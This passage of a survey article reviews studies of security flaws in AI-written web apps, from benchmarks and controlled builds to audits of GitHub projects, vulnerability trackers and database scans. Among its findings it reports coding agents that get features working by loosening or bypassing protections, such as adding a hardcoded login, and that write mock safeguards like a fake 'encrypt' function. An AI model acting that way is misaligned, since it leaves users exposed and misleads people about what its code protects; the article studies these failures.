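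The printed Go program suggests otherwise. It contains a function named `ensureLoggedIn`, which sends visitors who aren't logged in to the login page, and a page with the text "Secret settings page". A comment calls the function a "decorator equivalent"; in Python, a decorator can add a check to an existing function. The researchers had translated the Python scenarios into Go by hand, so they probably wrote the comment, and the function was probably part of the code they gave the models. If so, a model only had to apply an existing login check to a page marked as secret. The low rate shows that models usually do this, but it is weak evidence of whether they would add authentication when nothing in the prompt suggested it.

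*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) has a similar problem. Its prompt for missing authentication describes "a simple login page that allows a user to change their email". The prompt does not explicitly require a login before the change, but it mentions logging in within the same phrase.

The word "secure" in a prompt may help a model less than a function named `ensureLoggedIn`, because the function's name nearly specifies which check to write. BaxBench describes one scenario as "a secure cloud storage app for string secrets". Without further security instructions, 51% of the working backends for that scenario had an access-control weakness. The share was 37% when the prompt also named and described the relevant weaknesses.

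SusVibes also contains security hints. Zhao and colleagues say on their conference slides that the requests include no security guidance, but the example on the same slide begins "Add a secure repo cloning method". Because of these hints and the general reminder, the main results don't show how agents respond to a security-neutral prompt, which describes the wanted functions without mentioning security. If the hints had any effect, they presumably raised the secure scores.

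SusVibes tends to exclude safeguards that the written request doesn't imply. An AI agent compares every line of the secure solution with the request and rejects code that the request neither requires nor reasonably implies, so that the agents being tested aren't penalised for failing to guess an arbitrary feature. If a project's developers had fixed a vulnerability by adding a cap on login attempts where none had existed, the request for the old login feature would not imply the cap, and the task would probably be dropped. SusVibes is therefore better at measuring whether agents supply implied safeguards than whether they think of others.

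### Scores that do not count the safeguards due

Suppose the notes app needs ten safeguards. Under the usual scoring, an app with nine of them fails if an exploit gets through the remaining gap, just as an app with none does. An app that lacks five can pass if the exploits test only the other five. The 79.3% figure from SusVibes is the share of working solutions that failed at least one security test, not the share of safeguards that agents left out. It also includes solutions that failed because agents wrote a safeguard badly.

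BaxBench offers part of the missing information. For each weakness, Vero and colleagues divide the number of working backends that have it by the number of working backends that could have it. These are some of their results without security instructions in the prompt:

| Scenario | Weakness | Share of working backends affected |
|---|---|---|
| Storing secrets | Improper access control | 51% |
| Storing credit card numbers | Improper access control | 1% |
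| Managing mailing-list subscriptions | Incorrect authorization | 68% |
| Login page | Incorrect authorization | 1% |
| Login page | Poorly protected credentials | 11% |
| Monitoring online services | Poorly protected credentials | 94% |

The rates for the same weakness vary greatly between applications, which a single overall score would hide. An average for "access control" would depend heavily on whether the designers had included more apps like the secret store or more like the credit card service. The table still doesn't separate missing checks from faulty ones, because CWE-284 covers both and a successful exploit shows only that the attack worked. It also includes only the weaknesses that Vero and colleagues listed for each scenario, so the missing cap on login attempts isn't counted.

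*A.S.E 2.0* (November 2026), a study of code generation in existing projects, records "Missing" as a separate type of failure, for code with no acceptable set of safeguards. It also suggests why agents leave safeguards out. They rarely search a project for security-related code, and the relevant check may be in a central access-control module that looks nothing like the feature they are writing. When they do retrieve a safeguard, they often leave it unused or apply it wrongly. Recording missing safeguards separately makes these failures easier to tell apart. Calculating an omission rate, the share of cases in which a safeguard was applicable and absent, also requires a list of every safeguard the program should have had.

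## Applications built from prompts that do not mention security

The most direct way to learn which safeguards an AI adds on its own is to have it build a whole application from a prompt that does not mention security, then check which safeguards are missing. This is closer to the case of the vibe-coded notes app than a benchmark task in which the AI restores one deleted feature. However, checking a whole application takes a lot of work, so these studies are small. The largest covers 75 programs, and the others cover 15 or fewer. Most come from companies that sell security products or services.

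### Fifteen apps from five agents

Tenzai, a security company with its own AI agent for attacking software, ran the best-known test in December 2025. It had Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Replit and Devin each build a shopping site, a forum and a file server from identical prompts. The prompts specified functions and technologies but included no security guidelines, according to Tenzai's description in the programme of AppSec Day Israel (2026), where it presented the work. Tenzai searched the 15 codebases with three static scanners (CodeQL, Semgrep and Snyk) and tested the apps with its attacking agent and with Claude Code. People verified every finding.

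SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports 69 vulnerabilities in total, while the conference programme lists 70. *Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit, Devin*, a blog post by the programmer xhack-net, summarises "Bad Vibes", Tenzai researcher Ori David's January 2026 account. It gives 13 vulnerabilities each for Codex, Cursor and Replit, 14 for Devin and 16 for Claude Code. David told The Information that the aim had been to find the most secure tool, but that "we don't really have a winner".

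These totals include both faulty code and missing code, so the counts for individual protections are more useful here. Those counts come from SecurityWeek, xhack-net and the API company Zuplo, which all draw on Tenzai's results.

| Protection | Apps or agents that supplied it |
|---|---|
| CSRF protection | 0 of 15 apps (two had attempts that failed) |
| Security headers | 0 of 15 apps |
| Rate limiting on login | 1 of 15 apps, and Tenzai's agent bypassed it |
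| Restricting which addresses the server will fetch | 0 of 5 agents |
| Rejecting orders for a negative quantity | 1 of 5 agents |
| Rejecting products with a negative price | 2 of 5 agents |

Claude Code wrote the only login limit, and Tenzai's agent bypassed it by forging `X-Forwarded-For`, a header where a proxy records the visitor's original network address. If an app counts failed logins by that address and accepts whatever the header contains, an attacker can put a new address in each request and never reach the limit.

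The row on fetching addresses covers a prompt for link previews, a feature that fetches a web address supplied by the user. Tenzai had chosen this prompt as a trap. A server can often reach internal machines that outsiders can't, so a user who enters an internal address can make the server send requests there, which is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). All five agents built the preview without adequately restricting where the server could connect.

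The prompts didn't say that customers must order a positive number of items, and four agents built apps that accepted negative orders, which would reduce the total price. Tenzai attributes this to the agents lacking the common sense that human developers have. That may be right, but the test didn't measure it because no human programmers built the same apps.

None of the 15 apps had working CSRF protection, but that result is still compatible with agents protecting one app in six. If each app independently had a chance *p* of getting working protection, the chance of seeing none in 15 apps would be (1 − *p*)^15, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 18%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 15 apps came from only three sets of requirements and one choice of technologies.

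The omission rate for CSRF protection also depends on how many apps needed it. If an app's own script adds a login token to each request, instead of relying on a cookie, another site can't forge the request. None of the 15 apps had the protection, which is an omission rate of 100% only if all 15 relied on cookies that browsers would send with a forged request.

Tenzai later tried three remedies on the same prompts: adding general security instructions, having an agent analyse the prompt and insert security requirements before the build, and having the coding agent review its finished code. It reports that they solve many of the problems but not all, and the programme gives no figures for any of the three.

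This is more hopeful than the January post, which, according to xhack-net, cited research in which three kinds of security prompt made no meaningful difference. Those prompts closely resemble the hints that Zhao and colleagues gave agents in SusVibes. The results don't necessarily conflict, because an agent reminded of security can add headers or a login limit with a few standard lines, while a SusVibes task may require it to notice one particular danger in a large project.

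### Access rules that the prompt did state

Tenzai's prompts did not mention login limits or CSRF, but they included clear, detailed rules for who was allowed to do what. The agents handled simple access rules reasonably well and made mistakes as the rules became more complex.

xhack-net describes two of these mistakes. The shopping site built by Codex checked who owned an order only when the visitor had the role "shopper", so users with other roles could read anyone's orders. Claude Code's site checked the owner before letting a logged-in user delete a product, but let visitors who weren't logged in delete any product. A condition like this one would have the same effect in the notes app:

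```
if user and note.owner != user:
    refuse()
```

When nobody is logged in, `user` is empty, so the condition is false and the program never calls `refuse()`. In both of Tenzai's examples, the agent wrote an ownership check but got its condition wrong, so these are errors of commission. Stating the rule in the prompt can't fully prevent them, because Tenzai's prompts already stated it.

Infinum's *Security Gaps in Vibe-Coded Applications* describes an app in which a requested safeguard was easy to bypass. Infinum, a software company that also sells security testing, asked Gemini Pro for a project tracker with an API "that distinguishes between user and admin permissions". The app had both roles, but the registration request included a `role` field, and anyone who changed its value from "user" to "admin" became an administrator. No route checked who owned a task or project, so any logged-in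 user could read, change or delete other people's data. The prompt also asked for a lightweight app that focused exclusively on necessary features, which may have discouraged the model from adding anything extra.

The largest study of this kind is a master's thesis from the University of Turku. Khan (2026), in *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, gave three models five tasks: user authentication, role-based access, file uploads, payments and webhooks (messages that one service sends automatically to another). Khan chose the tasks based on how many questions about them appeared on the programming forum Stack Overflow, how many related projects were on GitHub and how severe the related risks listed by OWASP were. Each prompt described the functions of a backend to be built in the Python framework FastAPI and gave no security guidance. Each model attempted each task five times,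 producing 75 backends in total.

Khan first scanned the source code with Bandit and Semgrep, then ran the backends and sent them automatically generated requests. Khan then attacked 30 of the backends by hand, selected for extreme results in the earlier tests. The scans mainly reported configuration problems. The manual attacks exposed SSRF, steps carried out in an unsafe order, and mass assignment, in which a program stores every field a user sends, including ones the user shouldn't control. Infinum's `role` field shows what mass assignment can lead to.

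A high proportion of DeepSeek V3.2's backends built successfully, but its code was the most vulnerable. Some of it let one user reach another's data by changing an identifier, as Ana did with Ben's note. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote safer code that worked less often. Part of its safety advantage may be an artefact, since an attacker can't reach anything in a backend that doesn't start. Khan called these two models and the third, GPT-5.2, directly, without an agent that could run the code and fix it, and required the whole Python program to fit in one file. These conditions gave the models less opportunity to add protections than Tenzai's agents had. Because Khan picked the 30 backends for their extreme results, the manual findings can't be converted into a rate for all 75.

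### Safeguards that agents add unasked

Agents do add some protections that the prompt does not mention. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, published in April 2026, Ong and Vikati measured several of these individually, testing Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. Each agent built the same web app three times with FastAPI and three times with Next.js, a JavaScript framework, for a total of 12 apps. The app lets users register, create and search jobs, and upload files to them, and it lets administrators manage users.

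The agents received six prompts in sequence, each building on the last. The prompts stated many safeguards as functional requirements. For instance, users should see only their own jobs, and ordinary users who requested an administration page should be refused. Ong and Vikati then ran 33 behavioural probes, which attempt a misuse on the running program and check whether anything stops it. Of these, 25 checked the stated requirements and eight checked for protections the prompts did not mention. The table shows the results for those eight, with the three header tests in one row, and adds password hashing, which the prompts also did not mention.

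| Protection | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing stored passwords | 6 of 6 apps | 6 of 6 apps |
| Not revealing which email addresses have accounts | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Blocking file names that lead outside the upload folder | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Handling negative page numbers | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Rejecting the password "a" | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Slowing down 20 rapid failed logins | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
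| Each of three security headers | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Agents sometimes include protections that the prompt doesn't mention. All 12 apps hashed passwords properly, though nine accepted a one-letter password. Whether agents include a protection may depend on where it belongs in the code. An app with passwords needs code to store them, and hashing is now a usual part of that code. A cap on login attempts needs a separate component that counts failures, and the login works without it. The prompts may also have helped with the file names, since they told the agents to put the job's number in the name of each stored file.

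Password hashing seems to have become more common in AI-written code. *Security of LLM-generated Code* tested seven older tools, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, on 81 short prompts each. In the 567 snippets, it counted 210 cases of poorly protected credentials, mostly passwords stored or compared as plain text, even though every prompt aimed at that weakness asked for hashing. The comparison with newer tools is rough, because many of the snippets were fragments and GPT-4o checked for this weakness. The paper also counted 16 cases of missing authentication. Its list of 12 weaknesses did not include CSRF, login limits or missing authorization, so it can't show whether those have changed.

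Tenzai's results closely match Ong and Vikati's on two protections, although they used different prompts and checking methods. None of their 27 apps set the security headers they looked for, and only one tried to limit logins. Ong and Vikati did not test for CSRF protection, and their app had little need for it because the prompt told the agents to read the login token from a request header instead of a cookie.

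Ong and Vikati found that neither agent limited login attempts in the app itself, but they point out that a proxy in front of the app may do so.

### What the framework supplies

Tenzai found no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting (XSS) in any of the 15 apps. In an XSS attack, an attacker saves a script where the app expects text, and the script runs in the browser of whoever views it. If Ben could put a script in a note and share the note with Ana, the script could take actions in the app as Ana.

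The agents prevented SQL injection by passing user input to the database separately from the command. They were less deliberate about XSS. According to AppSec Day Israel's programme, their code often did nothing to clean the input, but they used frontend frameworks correctly, which kept the flaws from being exploitable. A frontend framework builds the page in the browser and normally converts text so that the browser displays a script instead of running it, even if the programmer hasn't asked for this protection or doesn't know about it.

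Infinum's project tracker was built without such a framework. Gemini Pro wrote its pages in plain JavaScript and inserted users' text through `innerHTML`, a browser feature that treats text as page code, which led to XSS throughout the app. A framework would ordinarily have prevented this kind of fault, but Infinum also used a different model and prompt from Tenzai's, so the missing framework may not be the only cause.

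Ong and Vikati's test allows a fairer comparison, because the same agents built the same app in two frameworks.

| Framework | Claude Code, stated requirements met | Codex, stated requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| FastAPI | 96% in all three runs | 92% in all three runs |
| Next.js | 73% on average, from 60% to 92% | 75% on average, from 56% to 88% |

The choice of framework mattered far more than the choice of agent. Ong and Vikati trace about half of the gap between FastAPI and Next.js to six tests that FastAPI makes easier. FastAPI includes a component that controls which other websites may read the app's replies and another that rejects badly formed requests before they reach the agent's code. In Next.js, the agents had to write or choose these parts themselves. Two of Claude Code's three Next.js apps accepted an uploaded `.exe` program, although the prompt allowed only CSV and JSON files.

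Neither framework limits login attempts or sets the tested headers by default, and none of the apps added these protections. Ong and Vikati say that adding login limits takes about five lines because suitable packages exist, but someone has to decide to install one. They expect different results from frameworks with other security defaults, such as Django and Rails. Results from one framework therefore may not hold for AI-written apps in general. This also applies to Khan's thesis, since all 75 backends used FastAPI.

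Agents inherit a framework's risky defaults along with its helpful ones. By default, FastAPI publishes a description of every route in the app, which helps developers but can also help an attacker. Both agents left this description public after being told to configure the app for production.

Models sometimes override a safe default. Flask, another Python framework, has a debug mode, off by default, that gives visitors an interactive console and can let an attacker run code on the server. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, enabling debug mode accounted for 69% of the 381 cases of exposed information, the most common weakness in the study. Only Amazon's CodeWhisperer never enabled it.

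Defaults can't explain all of the agents' success at avoiding SQL injection. In a later test by Datadog, four of six apps contained handwritten database commands, and the models still passed user input separately every time. They seem to have learned this as the normal way to write a query. Limits on login attempts have not become normal in the same way, perhaps because so much example login code omits them.

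### Protections written but never connected

DryRun Security, which sells AI code review, had three coding agents (Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each build two applications from specifications that contained no security guidance. One was an app for tracking children's allergies and family contacts, and the other was a multiplayer browser racing game with user accounts. The agents worked in stages, as a development team would, and submitted each feature as a pull request, a set of changes offered for review before they are added to the project.

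Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports the results, which DryRun released in March 2026. Across 38 scans, DryRun's own review tool found 143 security issues, and 26 of the 30 pull requests had at least one. The 38 scans appear to consist of the 30 pull requests, two scans of the starting code and six of the finished apps, so the total may count some issues more than once. The final scans give a clearer picture:

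| Application | Issues at the start | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy tracker | 9 | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| Racing game | 0 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

Every codebase contained a function for rate limiting, but no agent had connected it to the app. In a web app, code like this usually takes the form of middleware, a function that the server runs on a request before the request reaches its route. The programmer has to write the function and also tell the server when to use it:

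```
def limit_logins(request):
    if failed_attempts(request.address) > 5:
        refuse()

app.before("/login", limit_logins)
```

Without the last line, the server never calls the function, so the application lacks the safeguard, just as it would lack an ownership check that no route calls. The agents may not have written all of the rate limiters, since at least the allergy tracker had some code before the first pull request.

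The racing game had a similar gap in authentication. The agents wrote middleware that correctly checked the login on ordinary requests. But multiplayer games also use WebSockets, connections that stay open so that the server and the browser can exchange messages quickly. The browser opens a WebSocket with an upgrade request, which separate code handles, and all three agents left the login check out of that code. In the finished games, a player could open this connection without logging in.

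DryRun also found that every version of the allergy tracker lacked the `state` parameter when users logged in through another service. This unpredictable value protects the login against CSRF by tying the other service's reply to the browser that started the login. Other common faults were routes that let anyone delete data without logging in, and servers that accepted game scores from the player's browser without checking them.

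DryRun used its own product to count the issues, while Tenzai had people confirm each finding. The missing WebSocket check appeared in the final scans of all three games, so it is unlikely to be a random false alarm, though it could still be a systematic mistake by the tool. The total of 143 issues deserves more caution than the specific, repeated findings.

### Newer models

The agents that Tenzai tested in December 2025 ran on models that their makers have since replaced. The closest thing to a repeat on newer models is Datadog Security Labs' *Putting models to the secure coding test* (August 2026), which tested Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 in Codex and Composer 2.5 in Cursor. The prompt specified a "document portal" with a login, several user roles, file uploads, search and comments, but included no instructions for protecting any of them. Each agent built the portal twice, once directly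 and once after drawing up a plan. Planning made no consistent difference to security.

Some of these builds included protections that were almost entirely absent from Tenzai's. At least two of the six builds rate-limited the login routes. When Sonnet 5 planned first, it listed a security pass among its tasks but added CSRF protection only to the routes that manage login sessions, leaving the document and user routes exposed. GPT-5.5's planned version had neither CSRF protection nor rate limiting. The article contradicts itself about the version that Sonnet 5 built without a plan, first describing CSRF protection on every route that changes data and four rate limits, then saying that such measures were entirely absent.

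Newer models may therefore be starting to add these safeguards without being asked, but six apps from one prompt are too few to establish a trend. Datadog, which sells security scanning, built each version only once. It checked the apps with its own scanner and a code review by Sonnet 5, which reviewed its own work in two of the six cases. The review normally lists only its eight most serious findings, so a safeguard that the article doesn't mention may or may not be present.

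All six apps let any logged-in user open, download and comment on any document. Datadog Security Labs calls this the most serious failure in the test and concludes that models seem unable to work out the necessary access rules on their own. But Datadog acknowledges that the prompt never said documents were private, and a portal for searching and commenting on documents may be meant to let everyone read everything. At least two of the apps restricted who could delete a document, which fits a design where everyone can read a document but only its owner controls it. All six apps lack a safeguard that would be essential for medical records but may be unnecessary for a company's holiday forms.

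## Audits of published source code and vulnerability records

In a controlled build, researchers choose the prompt, and usually nobody uses the app afterward. To find out what happens in real projects, other researchers study public vulnerability records and code published on GitHub, the main site for sharing source code. These sources cover far more software, but they rarely record what the user asked the AI for.

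### Two hundred deployed applications

The most detailed audit of this kind is by Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They first had to find apps that an AI had written. Claude Code leaves a `.claude/` folder in a project, and Lovable, a platform that builds web apps from descriptions, puts its name in the page's metadata. A search of GitHub for these traces returned 74,800 projects, which Deng and colleagues narrowed down in four steps:

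1. They kept applications and tools with some documentation, at least 500 lines of code and at least ten commits, a commit being a saved set of changes. This left 38,078 projects.
2. They kept projects whose first commit came from an AI and in which an AI had written at least 90% of the commits and 90% of the lines. They relied on signatures in the commits, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. This left 9,041 projects.
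3. Of these, 8,695 were web applications, and 984 of the web applications had a working public site.
4. They picked 200 of the 984 at random.

The 90% rule excludes projects in which people rewrote much of the AI's code, so the results describe apps with little human repair. The 9,041 projects had a median size of 8,254 lines and a median time from first to last commit of just over eight days.

Two AI agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and GitHub Copilot with GPT-5.3-Codex, each audited every app twice, with different security instructions each time. The 800 audits produced 11,150 reports. After Deng and colleagues merged duplicates and removed faults that an AI had not introduced, 2,125 remained. Another agent then checked whether an attacker could exploit each one. It traced whether a user's input could reach the weak point, looked for protections on the way, and tried to build a harmless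 test attack on the live site. This left 1,287 candidates. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each candidate and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error is about four percentage points, much smaller than for the 15 apps in Tenzai's test. The average app had 5.9 vulnerabilities, and the reviewers rated 66% of all vulnerabilities critical or high.

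Broken access control was the most common category, with 339 vulnerabilities in 64% of the apps. About three quarters of these were in server code, where the notes app's ownership check belongs. One affected site, a platform for healthcare providers, exposed a large amount of customer information.

Deng and colleagues report OWASP's much lower figure for broken access control alongside their own 64%, but warn against comparing the two directly because the datasets differ in scope and in how people looked for faults.

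### Eight ways the faults arose

Two of the authors read the code, comments and commit history to work out how each vulnerability arose. They labelled the cases independently in their own words, then merged the labels into eight failure modes.

| Failure mode | Vulnerabilities | Share | How the fault arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | 658 | 55.5% | The agent breaks a rule that safe code must follow but the request doesn't spell out |
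| Demo-oriented design | 174 | 14.7% | The agent designs the app to work in a demonstration, with weak or mock protections |
| Incomplete propagation | 110 | 9.3% | The agent protects one part of the program but not other parts that need the same protection |
| Function fixes that weaken a control | 100 | 8.4% | The agent gets rid of an error by loosening or bypassing a protection |
| User-dependent security | 72 | 6.1% | The agent leaves a security step to a user who may not know about it |
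| Forgotten obligations | 50 | 4.2% | The agent postpones a security task and never returns to it |
| Hallucination | 13 | 1.1% | The agent relies on a technical feature that doesn't exist |
| Insecure instructions | 9 | 0.8% | The agent follows an instruction to do something unsafe |

Hidden security rules include hashing passwords, validating input and checking permissions on the server. If an agent builds the notes app without the ownership check, the fault falls in this category. So does an example from Deng and colleagues, in which a program writes a response from an outside service into a web page without converting the characters that the browser would treat as code, a step called escaping. An attacker can use this for cross-site scripting. Because the category also includes errors of commission like this one, or like a database query built from raw input, the 55.5% is not the share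 of missing safeguards.

The figure also doesn't measure the share of safeguards that nobody mentioned. Deng and colleagues could identify an insecure instruction only if the project's files or comments preserved it, and the same must be true of a request for protection. If a user asked for an ownership check in a chat window and the agent ignored the request, the published code would look as though nobody had mentioned one.

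Incomplete propagation more clearly involves missing code. In one app, the agent added a check for an API key, a secret string that a program sends to show it has permission. It applied the check to a new group of routes but left 11 existing routes open. In simplified form, the code looked like this:

```
app.before("/api/v1", check_api_key)

app.route("/api/v1", new_routes)
app.route("/extract-frames-scene", old_handler)
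app.route("/whisper-transcribe", old_handler)
```

The check runs only for addresses that begin with `/api/v1`, so anyone can use the two routes at the bottom. Sometimes a new route instead bypasses a check that the rest of the program enforces. For example, the owner of the notes app might ask for a printable version of each note, and the agent might add a route for it without copying the ownership check from `/notes/17`. A tool that compares similar routes has a good chance of finding such a gap, because the program contains the check elsewhere.

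Forgotten obligations also leave a clue in the code. One app had a login route like this:

```
def sign_in(email, password):
    user = find_user(email)
    # TODO: check the password
    log_in(user)
```

The app's database had no password field yet, so the agent left a comment to add the password check later. Nobody added it, and anyone who knew an account's email address could log in to that account on the public site. Deng and colleagues rated 90% of the faults in this group as critical or high severity, compared with 58% for hidden security rules. Many of these gaps should be easy to catch by searching the code for "TODO" comments before release.

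Fixes that get a feature working but weaken a control come from debugging. One agent worked around an error in the login service Supabase by adding a second login route with a hardcoded username and password. This is an error of commission because the agent added something dangerous. If an agent deletes a check that is blocking a feature, the finished program looks the same as one that never had the check, and only the commit history shows the difference. A test in which an agent builds an app from one prompt will mostly miss such faults, because nobody reports broken features afterward.

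Two of the printed examples only appear to encrypt secrets. In the demo-oriented example, a function called `encrypt` only converts secret tokens to Base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. In the hallucinated example, the program calls an encryption function that doesn't exist, and its error handling hides the failure, so it keeps storing secrets without effective encryption.

The example of user-dependent security is a missing configuration entry. An app saved backups of its database in the project folder, and its owner published the folder on GitHub, exposing names, email addresses and hashed passwords. An entry in `.gitignore`, the file that lists what to leave out, would have prevented this. With insecure instructions, by contrast, the fault starts with the request. One project's instruction file contained a request to disguise an API key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts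 each letter along the alphabet, and the agent did so.

### How many of the faults are omissions

These categories describe how a fault arose, so they give only a rough idea of how many vulnerabilities consist of missing code. There would be 160 such omissions (13.5% of the total) if only incomplete propagation and forgotten obligations counted, and 890 (75%) if all the hidden security rules and user-dependent steps counted too.

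The OWASP categories narrow this range only a little. The audit found 199 faults in the injection category, which includes cross-site scripting, so at least 459 of the 658 broken hidden rules must be other kinds of fault. But some of those 459 could be weak encryption or badly written permission checks. Deng and colleagues say the access-control category covers both missing and incomplete checks.

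Even an exact count of omissions wouldn't give an omission rate, because the audit didn't record how many apps needed each safeguard. The 64% figure for broken access control is closer to an omission rate because it counts apps, but it overstates omissions by including apps whose permission checks exist but don't work. It also understates the rate among apps that needed access control, because it divides by all 200 apps, including any that had nothing private to protect.

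### How far to trust the audit

The two reviewers agreed closely. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.87, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If *p* is the share of cases on which reviewers agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is

(*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

A high value means that the reviewers applied their standards consistently, but they could still have been wrong, particularly since both had read the same AI-written report on each candidate.

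Deng and colleagues also tested whether the audit missed vulnerabilities. They ran it on Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure online shop that OWASP provides for training, and it found 95.7% of the known flaws. The models may have done well partly because solutions to Juice Shop are widely available online, although some of its flaws became public only after the models' training data ended. Juice Shop also has an established list of flaws. In an unfamiliar app, an auditor first has to work out what should be private, which was already unclear for the document portal in Datadog's test.

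In another check, two outside security researchers examined 20 projects without seeing the audit's results and found nothing the audit had missed. Deng and colleagues use the rule of three to conclude that the miss rate is below 15%. Under this rule, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, and 3/20 is 15%. But each trial here is a project, so the limit applies to the share of projects in which such reviewers would find something the audit missed. The share of individual vulnerabilities that the audit missed could be higher.

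People can overlook missing code too. The code readers in Basili and Selby's experiment missed many omissions even with a specification, and the researchers who checked these 20 projects presumably did not have one. If both the agents and the researchers overlooked an absent safeguard, it would not count as a miss.

Requiring that a vulnerability be exploitable takes account of protection outside the code, but it tends to exclude safeguards whose absence only weakens a defence. A missing security header, for instance, often does harm only in combination with another fault, and it has no weak point that a user's input could reach.

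The results suggest that the audit left out many such absences. In the tests by Tenzai and by Ong and Vikati, every app lacked the headers in question. OWASP classes missing headers as security misconfiguration, but Deng and colleagues found that category in only 36.5% of their apps. Hosting services may have added the headers to some of the other apps, but probably not to most of them. A harmless test attack also can't delete another user's data or try thousands of passwords, so some missing ownership checks and login limits may have been hard to confirm. The audit didn't leave out all such absences, since the examples of hidden rules include password hashing, which matters mainly after someone has stolen the database.

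The share of apps missing at least one safeguard they needed could therefore be higher than 91%. It could also be lower, because some of the 182 apps may have contained only errors of commission.

The sample is limited because all 200 apps were open source and Deng and colleagues searched for traces of only two tools, Claude Code and Lovable. Claude also audited code that Claude had written and may have the same blind spots in both roles, although the GPT-based auditor offers some protection. When Deng and colleagues analysed the projects from each tool separately, the failure modes ranked similarly in both groups (a correlation of 0.86). They also replayed 70 cases with different prompts and models to see what would prevent the faults.

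### Records of disclosed flaws

An audit starts with a set of programs and looks for flaws. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker run by the university's Systems Software & Security Lab, starts with flaws that someone has already disclosed and looks for those that an AI introduced. The Vibe Security Radar method has four main stages:

1. Take a public advisory and find the commit that fixed the flaw.
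2. Use `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find the commit that introduced it.
3. Look for an AI tool's signature on that earlier commit.
4. Have a language model judge whether the commit really caused the flaw.

By March 24, 2026, the tracker had linked 78 flaws to AI tools, and 43 of those flaws were of critical or high severity. It had scanned 46,831 advisories, but only about 11,200 (24%) had a fix it could trace.

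Dividing 78 by either number would be a mistake. *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, published by the technology news site The Register, reports that the project's founder, Hanqing Zhao, called an earlier count of 74 a lower bound and not a ratio. The tracker can't recognise AI-written code without a signature. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Zhao estimated the true number at 400 to 700 across open-source software. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that runs on users' own computers, had more than 300 advisories and relied heavily on vibe coding, but its developers had removed most of the signatures, and the team could confirm only about 20 cases.

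Other studies of public code depend on similar traces. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub for comments crediting one of four AI tools and found 82,413 candidate files. They think these files are only a fraction of the AI-assisted code on the site.

The monthly count in the Vibe Security Radar rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. AI tools were also writing more code and signing more of it, so the rise doesn't show that AI-written code became less safe. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) found a similar rise in advisories where the fix or the project's files showed traces of AI, from 36 in 2025 to 431 in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly all the direct evidence came from commit messages.

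The tracker's dashboard has no breakdown by type of weakness. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, a university news article from April 2026, mentions command injection, authentication bypass and server-side request forgery, but gives no count for any of them. The ten newest entries on the March dashboard have short descriptions, which allow a rough sorting:

- Three appear to be missing protections. In a program called MyTube, a visitor without an account could register a passkey and become an administrator. PDFME, a tool for PDF files, could run out of memory while unpacking a malicious file. OpenClaw failed to check whether a file link led outside the folder it was supposed to stay in.
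- Six appear to be faulty code or settings. For example, OpenClaw compared a list of approved users with display names, which anyone could change, when it should have used fixed ID numbers.
- The remaining entry concerns physical attacks on encryption software and doesn't fit clearly in either group.

Half of the ten entries concern OpenClaw, so they say little about AI-written software in general.

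The tracing method may also work less well for omissions, because `git blame` needs an existing line to look up. If a programmer fixes the notes app by changing an unsafe query, the command shows who wrote the old query. If the fix only adds the two missing lines of the ownership check, the tracker has to infer from the surrounding code which commit should have included the check. The project uses an AI investigator that can search the history, but its published method has no specific rule for fixes that only add lines.

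A larger gap comes from which flaws get a public record. Missing checks are well represented in the records for products that many people install. GCVE's *CWE-862 Missing Authorization*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 18,868 records for that weakness. The most recent, from October 2026, concerns an add-on for WordPress, the website publishing system. A public record is useful because everyone who runs the add-on needs to know about the flaw. Nobody else runs the notes app, so its owner can repair the server without telling anyone.

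The notes app's missing ownership check would appear in the tracker only if someone found it, reported it and got it into a public database. The owner would also have to publish the code and the fix, and the faulty commit would need an AI signature. Most privately run sites would not meet several of these conditions. When such sites are covered, many of them may be combined in a single record. For example, CVE-2025-48757 describes insufficient row-level security in the databases behind sites that Lovable generated.

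Deng and colleagues found about fifteen times as many vulnerabilities in the 200 apps they audited as the tracker had linked to AI in all the public advisories it scanned. The two projects used different standards, but the gap shows that few of the vulnerabilities an audit can find reach the public record. The source code of those 200 apps was public, but when an owner keeps the code private, outsiders can examine only the running site.

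## Scans of live applications

Many AI-built apps keep their data in a hosted database that the visitor's browser contacts directly. An outsider who has only the site's address can check one important safeguard by requesting data without logging in and seeing whether the database returns it. The test takes seconds and doesn't need the source code, so researchers have run it on hundreds of thousands of sites.

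### How a scanner finds open data

Suppose the notes app stores its notes with Supabase, a company that hosts databases for web apps. The script in the app's page needs the database's address and a key to fetch a note, and every visitor's browser downloads both with the page. All visitors get the same key, so it doesn't identify who is making a request. According to Supabase's *Aikido*, a page about a scanning tool, some access through the public key is expected, and security depends on setting up row-level security correctly.

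A scanner looks for the address and key in the page, requests a table without logging in, and records whether any rows come back.

Because no server code stands between the browser and the notes, row-level security has to do the job of the ownership check. The rules might look like this:

```
alter table notes enable row level security;

create policy "owners read their notes" on notes
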